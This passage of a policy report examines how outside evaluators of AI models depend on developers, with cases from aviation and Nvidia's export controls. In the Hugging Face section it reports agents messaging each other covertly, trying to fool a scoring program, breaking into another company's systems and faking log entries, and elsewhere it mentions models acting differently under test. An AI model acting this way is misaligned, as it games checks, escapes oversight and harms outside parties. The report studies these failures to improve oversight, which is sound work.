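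Suppose a neocloud makes $20,000 a year from each small start-up it serves in a country with a smuggling problem. Checking each one costs $15,000, and there is a 0.1% chance that it is a front that will lead to a $10 million fine, which is an expected loss of $10,000. The neocloud would lose an average of $5,000 on each customer, so it drops them all, even though 999 in 1,000 are honest. Those customers may then move to a provider that doesn't check them.

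Several features of a rule can prevent this:

- A safe harbour would remove the $10,000 expected loss for a neocloud that made the required checks, and the start-ups would be worth keeping again.
- A threshold can exempt small customers from most checks, as the proposals for cloud providers do.
- The regulator can offer to decide hard cases itself, so that a provider doesn't have to choose between a risky customer and a lost one.
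- A provider that refuses a customer on legal grounds can be made to give its reasons in writing and to hear an appeal.

European banking rules already contain versions of the last idea. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Banking Authority tells banks to consider other ways of managing the risk before refusing a customer, and to document the decision. A 2014 EU directive goes further and gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic bank account.

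A right to service would fit computing poorly. A basic bank account is limited and cheap to provide, but a computing provider with a waiting list has to turn some customers away, and it can always blame a shortage of chips. The regulator would learn more by requiring large providers to publish how many applicants they accepted and refused, by country and customer size. It could then see if a provider turned away nearly every small customer from Indonesia while it had machines to spare.

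## Protecting outside testers who depend on the developer

Fines and lost privileges deter an AI developer only if someone outside the company can find out what went wrong inside it. That job falls largely to outside evaluators, who can do very little without the developer's help.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would hide its mistakes from its supervisors. Before release, only the developer has the model. The evaluator needs permission to run it, enough computing time to do so often, records of its behavior in training, and engineers who can explain them. Because the evaluator will see trade secrets, it signs a confidentiality agreement and then needs permission to publish. Some evaluators also take the developer's money. The developer can refuse any of these, and the evaluator will want them again for the next model.

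METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its choices. It offered the participating companies a "silent exit", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases chose not to make an unflattering claim.

Evaluators that depend on a developer can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, coarse staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR more access.

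### What a developer can restrict

| What the developer limits | How this weakens a finding |
| --- | --- |
| Versions of the model | Bad behaviour may appear only in versions the evaluator never runs |
| Records | The evaluator can't tell whether a failure is rare or common |
| Time and computing | Rare failures go unseen |
| Questions | A serious problem just outside the agreed scope stays out of the report |
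| Conversations with staff | The evaluator misreads records and doesn't learn which ones are missing |
| Publication | Readers can't check the evidence, or never see the result |
| Choice and pay of the evaluator | Lenient evaluators get more work |

Evaluators used to receive mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. These reasons hold even though Apollo Research sells evaluation services and would gain from wider access.

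An evaluator with limited time can check only a small sample of tasks. If it observes 300 independent tasks and sees no sabotage, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the developer runs 100,000 such tasks a day, nearly 1,000 of them could still involve sabotage.

A right to block publication does more damage when a developer can choose among several reports. In a hypothetical case, half of all models are unsafe, and a test passes all of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. If the developer commissions one test and publishes a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 17%. If it commissions three independent tests and publishes only the best result, an unsafe model has a 49% chance of at least one pass, and a published pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 33%. Readers can't adjust for the other two tests without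 knowing they took place, so an agreement should make the start of an evaluation public, even if the result has to wait.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Aviation offers a well-documented warning about testers who depend on the developer. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

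The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so for decades it has authorised people in the industry to do some of the checking. It originally appointed these people itself, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing picked the employees who would act for the FAA and managed them through its own office. These roughly 1,500 employees had to judge Boeing's designs as the regulator would, while Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

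After an 18-month investigation, the US House transportation committee published a report in September 2020 that called the arrangement an inherent conflict of interest. The committee found that authorised representatives had in some cases failed to act for the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. In Boeing's simulator tests, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Representatives who knew about that result did not tell the FAA.

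A whistleblower gave the committee an internal survey from November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height. Of the representatives who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a technical decision, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But if nearly a third of testers fear reporting pressure, a system that relies on them to complain can't treat a low number of complaints as good evidence that pressure is rare.

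The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Taking certification work away from Boeing's employees would not have prevented this.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new representative and assign its own staff to advise representatives. Managers who harass or interfere with a representative risk civil fines, and the company must let representatives speak to the FAA directly. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA would otherwise have needed thousands of experts it could not quickly hire.

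The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its representatives in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first. Even if a law forbids a company from pressuring testers, the company can still do so as long as it pays their salaries.

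Most AI evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's representatives were, since they have their own employers and some refuse payment from developers. But they are worse off in another way, because Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the MAX, while an American AI developer can generally release a model without any evaluator's consent.

### Agreements with government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain are government institutes that test AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

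Taxpayers fund the institutes' staff, so they don't depend on the developers for their salaries. They can also bring knowledge that a private evaluator lacks, such as classified information about hackers. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

An institute that wanted to publish something embarrassing about a developer, or to delay a launch, would have no legal power under its testing agreement to insist on seeing the developer's next model. Its independence from the current government also matters, because a minister who wants good relations with AI companies can discourage it from pressing them.

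### METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when many of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They reported their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

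OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had been given accidentally impossible tasks, and they worked together to look for a way to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, it seems mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The investigators' access grew as they worked. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did. It had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching simply for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimated covered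 a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra time let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had left after two days, they would have published a wrong account of who was coordinating the other agents.

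Wijk and colleagues also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received computing credits of which they used about $400,000 worth. They took no payment. But OpenAI set important limits:

- It defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. Whether OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were any good was not among them.
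- The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had locked it away after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the original words.

METR had asked for more in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. Without such experiments, investigators could describe what the agents did but not establish how training had produced the behaviour.

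Some limits had nothing to do with OpenAI's terms. Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of this model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that agents had faked as experiments.

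The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the text. The investigation provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved but almost none about whether OpenAI should have prevented the incident, which a regulator would most want to know. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides which questions to investigate without asking the airline.

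### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who spoke of "employee-like access", promised to match him. The idea is that evaluators who work on site for months learn things that a visitor with a test account never would.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the missing text. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants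 METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Readers who see that a model was reviewed externally should therefore check which tier the reviewer was in.

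Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators permanently station examiners in the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but bank examiners work for the state, and the bank doesn't choose them and can't dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and, as far as the published terms show, could end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or how they work inside. The terms differ a good deal from Anthropic's with METR:

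| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information | Those OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
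| Publication | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four good questions for its team to investigate: whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice. But OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad, but an outsider who can't see the withheld information will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had a permitted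 reason.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for more access. In return, Transluce has kept the right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will do so. It takes no payment, and it can give its full findings, including those on internal models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can read findings that the public can't, but it is part of the organisation under review.

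METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose the evaluators well, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

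Goodfire's work is the least like an independent review. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be very useful, but a regulator should treat it as outside engineering help.

Critics focused on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish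 what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

These rules would do less harm if employees felt safe. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but either way, employees who saw them may hesitate to talk to an evaluator, much as Boeing's representatives hesitated to report pressure.

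Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also presents the pilot as part of its duties under the White House accord, whose requirement for outside assessment is much looser than Altman's promise.

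Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Until then, OpenAI has a limited pilot and intends to do more. A regulator shouldn't treat OpenAI's promise as fulfilled yet, though it is too early to call it broken.

### When the tester fails

An evaluator with more access can also do more harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests involving Irregular, a contractor that specialises in such work. A misconfiguration let models meant to attack practice targets reach real ones. The three organisations had not agreed to the tests and did not benefit from them.

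The episode suggests that outside testers can be careless too. When two organisations run a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the connection to the internet. Their agreement has to name who checks it. It should also say who monitors the test, who can stop it and who tells any victims.

Evaluators are targets for thieves too, because they hold secrets from several developers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably demand proof of good security from evaluators, but a small nonprofit may need help to meet that demand.

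Money is less of a problem for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few evaluators have that much. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once they were paid from a central pool and somebody rechecked their work. Both remedies would suit evaluators who can't afford to refuse a developer's fee.

### Laws that don't wait for consent

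Every arrangement so far depends on the developer's agreement, so the developers least willing to allow outside testing may avoid it altogether. Lawmakers in Illinois, California and the European Union have tried different ways to prevent this.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Developers will no longer decide whether an outsider examines them, though they may still influence how thorough the examination is. If each developer hires and pays its own auditor, Illinois will have copied the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, so the rules for choosing auditors matter as much as the audit requirement. The delay until 2028 is long for such a fast-moving industry, but it gives auditors time to train.

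In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to set standards and certify developers who chose to apply. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage that its model caused. That defence would give developers a strong reason to apply, and an equally strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier. For the scheme to work, the state would have to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers quickly.

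AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and rules on their conduct and independence. It does not by itself require developers to hire an auditor, so a register would be most useful alongside a law like Illinois's, which creates demand for audits but can't guarantee that enough honest auditors exist.

The European Union has the strongest power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies, or when it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be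 fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | What starts the check | Who does it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, from 2028 | An auditor | Possible dependence on the developer that pays |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The developer's application | A private body approved by the state | Developers may choose the most lenient body |
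| California AB 1405 | Another law or a contract | A registered auditor | Creates no audit by itself |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's decision | The Commission or its experts | Needs skilled staff and the will to use the power |

Officials have to be willing to use the EU's power, and a fine for refusing access works only if they can tell when a developer is hiding something. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so officials could struggle to apply them to a model that a company keeps for its own use. This gap is serious because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release.

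### Why developers support the California bills

AI developers have supported the California bills, which critics see as a sign of capture. They argue that a company that fears a strict law has good reason to back a mild one, since it can then help write the standards, secure protection from lawsuits and tell legislators that the problem is solved. Large developers can also afford certification more easily than small rivals can. The charge has some force against the original SB 813, because protection from lawsuits would have been very valuable to a developer, and the certifier would have influenced what the developer had to do to get it.

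Supporters reply that a testing law needs developers' daily cooperation, because their engineers must explain the records, set up access and say which tests would be meaningless. A company that helped shape a law is also less likely to challenge it in court or lobby a governor to veto it, as several companies did with SB 1047. Some developers may want a legal duty because it would bind competitors that now skip outside testing.

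A developer's support for a bill doesn't show which account is right, since it might back a weak bill for one reason and a sound bill for the other. The amendments it asks for are better evidence. Secure handling of model weights or more time to train auditors would make the law easier to carry out, whereas letting a developer choose its own auditor, or keep a liability defence after withholding evidence, would make the law easier to evade. Legislators could also add a burdensome requirement, such as random assignment of auditors, and see who still supports the bill. Critics of the original text of SB 813 have the stronger argument about the liability defence, but not about the idea of state-approved testers.

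### Terms for an access agreement

Even under a strong law, somebody has to write down what the evaluator may see and say. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the time runs out on a fixed date. An agreement that protects the evaluator as well would contain these terms:

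1. **Scope.** The evaluator chooses its questions within a broad subject and may follow evidence beyond the dates first agreed. Both sides announce the evaluation when it begins.
2. **Models.** The evaluator can run internal models and earlier versions, with safeguards switched off where the test requires it. After an incident, the developer preserves the models involved in a secure form that investigators can use.
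3. **Records.** The evaluator draws its own sample from a complete list, and the developer states in writing what the list leaves out.
4. **Staff.** Any employee may speak to the evaluator in private. The developer promises not to punish anyone for doing so, and a regulator or court can enforce the promise.
5. **People and money.** The developer may reject an individual evaluator only for stated security reasons or conflicts of interest. A pool or an outside funder pays the evaluator, which discloses free computing, earlier contracts and any offer to buy it.
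6. **Publication.** The developer has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to fix dangerous flaws and ask for redactions from a short, closed list. An outside arbiter settles disputes, and the evaluator may always say what it could not see or print and how that affects its conclusions.
7. **An official reader.** A public body with power over the developer receives the full report, including findings on models that are not for sale.
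8. **Ending the agreement.** The developer can't end the evaluation because of its findings. If either side ends it early, both publish their reasons.
9. **The evaluator's own duties.** The evaluator meets agreed security standards. For each test, one named person confirms that it can't reach real targets and has the power to stop it, and both sides agree in advance who will warn any victims and pay for the damage.

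## A case followed through: Nvidia and the US chip export controls

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and since 2022 the US government has relied on it to help keep the best of them out of China. For most of that time the company opposed tighter controls and said it had seen no evidence of smuggling. By December 2026 it was requiring many foreign customers to track their chips and had publicly accepted that Congress should limit what it could sell to China.

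### The first controls and the diffusion rule

In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It needed Nvidia to turn away Chinese buyers, and Nvidia stood to lose much of a large market. The company obeyed and designed slower chips for China that fell just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later to catch those chips, and Nvidia designed even slower ones. This was lawful, and regulators should expect it from a company that knows exactly what it may still sell.

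Chips sold to other countries could still reach China through resale. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how much computing power many countries could buy. According to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*, the rule exempted 18 allied countries, allowed orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, and added security conditions to prevent diversion. The government now needed Nvidia to ration its sales to other friendly countries, which could slow the company's growth in dozens of markets.

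Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and said it would do nothing for American security. Critics that don't sell chips also objected. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that making countries choose between the United States and China could strengthen China's position.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, though MeriTalk reports that BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. President Trump might well have dropped his predecessor's rule without Nvidia's opposition, but Nvidia had no reason to think that opposing it was a mistake.

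### The GAIN AI Act

Later in 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers and, while chips were scarce, probably most of its chance to sell advanced chips in China.

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and Republican senators. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) quotes him telling reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". Nvidia was opposing a bill with a similar purpose.

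The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress planned to leave the bill's language out of the annual defence bill and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). A year later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. Huang replied that he did not know its details, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported.

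The White House was also opening the Chinese market, on terms that would give the government a share of the money from sales it had restricted. In August 2025 it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips there if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump said in a post, quoted in Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips*, that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the United States.

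### Denials and prosecutions

Nvidia's chips can end up in China even if the company obeys every rule about its own sales, so the government also needed the company to look for diversion and report what it found. But a company that looked hard could lose good customers and give its opponents in Congress an argument for stricter laws.

In a November 2025 interview, Huang said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Several senators later read the claim back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

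On 8 December 2025, the day Trump allowed H200 sales, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s since at least November 2023. The Straits Times' *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men* explains the alleged method. Buyers falsely said the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a company in Houston, had pleaded guilty in October. Two other men were in custody and had not been convicted.

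A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two other people. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the indictment describes an intermediary in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants are also accused of using replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these allegations.

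People risk smuggling chips into China because the chips sell for much more there. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* reports that in October 2026 a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China. A smuggler would make up to $2.2 million on each rack. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $5.6 million, so the fine alone would deter a smuggler only if the chance of being caught was above 39%.

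Nvidia gets none of that mark-up. It earns the ordinary price whether a chip stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shenzhen, but it gains from the extra demand if it has chips to spare. It may not learn much about smuggling by asking its direct customers. Huang told senators in December 2026 that the smuggling happened further down the chain, among his "customers' customers' customer". His earlier denials may have been sincere, but a company's failure to find diversion is weak evidence that there was none if its inspectors could be looking at replicas.

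On 3 December 2026, Huang publicly conceded for the first time that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Even if he is right, that wouldn't settle whether Nvidia complied with the export controls, because the legal test of knowledge doesn't require certainty.

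### Whether chips could be tracked

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require chipmakers to track the location of their exported chips. The government would need Nvidia to build or support a tracking system and to report suspected diversion. Nvidia would bear the cost and could lose customers who feared American surveillance. When lawmakers proposed putting trackers in the hardware, Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

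In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course do it, though they had never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm this.

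Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has described the conversations publicly. But one of Nvidia's own products makes his account plausible. In December 2025, three months before the association's letter, the company revealed software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in.

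The two positions do not quite contradict each other. Software that locates a chip for a willing owner may fail against an owner who wants to hide it, so it was fair to call tracking "untested" against smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, especially because the bill would also accept site inspections and sworn statements from companies. The association also speaks for many chipmakers, and some may have been less prepared than Nvidia.

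At first the software could do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In early October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked about tracking, Nvidia said in a statement that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

### Megaspeed

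Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, had become one of Nvidia's large customers in the region. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments published their own timeline:

- In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed after noticing signs of possible diversion.
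- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.
- After the inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export laws.

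The government needed Nvidia to share its sales records and to be willing to cut off a valuable customer. Nvidia appears to have done both, but it is less clear how complete the ban was. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia's chips for eight months after the ban, either from Nvidia or through other companies. The report suggests that the chips then went to China. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship.

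The departments' timeline doesn't include those shipments. If Commerce approved them, the main question is why officials allowed sales to a company they were investigating. If it didn't, or if Nvidia's list covered only the parent company, the ban was easy to get around. Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter.

Huang explained the ban in his Senate testimony. He said Nvidia had tried to check the chips it had shipped, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

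This is hard to reconcile with Huang's defense of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed about five weeks earlier, when he said that his company had studied all its deployments and "counted every one". He may have meant only the chips that Megaspeed had installed. But chips still in boxes are the easiest to divert, so a count that leaves them out is weak evidence about smuggling.

The inquiry also concerned Jensen Huang. He told senators he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, and that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. According to MeriTalk, CNN reported that officials disagreed about the evidence. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had reached no conclusion. China rejects the allegation. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy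 and never gave her sensitive information.

A chief executive with undisclosed ties to a customer under investigation has a conflict of interest, whether or not there was espionage. Going by the known dates, Nvidia banned Megaspeed while the relationship was going on, which is some evidence that the conflict did not control the company's decisions. That evidence would be much weaker if the ban did not cover Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

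### Disagreements inside the government

The Commerce Department had the power to cut off Megaspeed by adding it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American technology. It did so on 24 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the department cited the risk of diversion, which requires much less evidence than a criminal charge.

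The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said publicly that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. He made clear that the decision was not his, saying "But Commerce has the pen" (quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

The department has not said why it waited. In a letter of 15 November, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused it of delaying despite repeated national security warnings.

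Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a *New York Times* report alleging that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China. The same report says that a company due to run a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese technology company is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The departments' joint statement instead praises Commerce's work under Lutnick and credits it for the Megaspeed investigation.

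These divisions affected what Nvidia had reason to fear. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access, but BIS had to enforce it. Trump, meanwhile, supported Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November over what he later described as a separate breach of the company's code of conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump had joined the board's meeting by telephone and afterwards said, "I made the deal," according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. He also cited Nvidia's share price as a reason, warning of a market collapse. Prosecutors had once declined to charge HSBC out of a similar fear.

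A company in Nvidia's position could expect one part of the government to investigate it, another to write stricter rules, and the president to protect its chief executive. It is hard to say how seriously the company should take a threat from any one of them.

### How Nvidia tightened its terms

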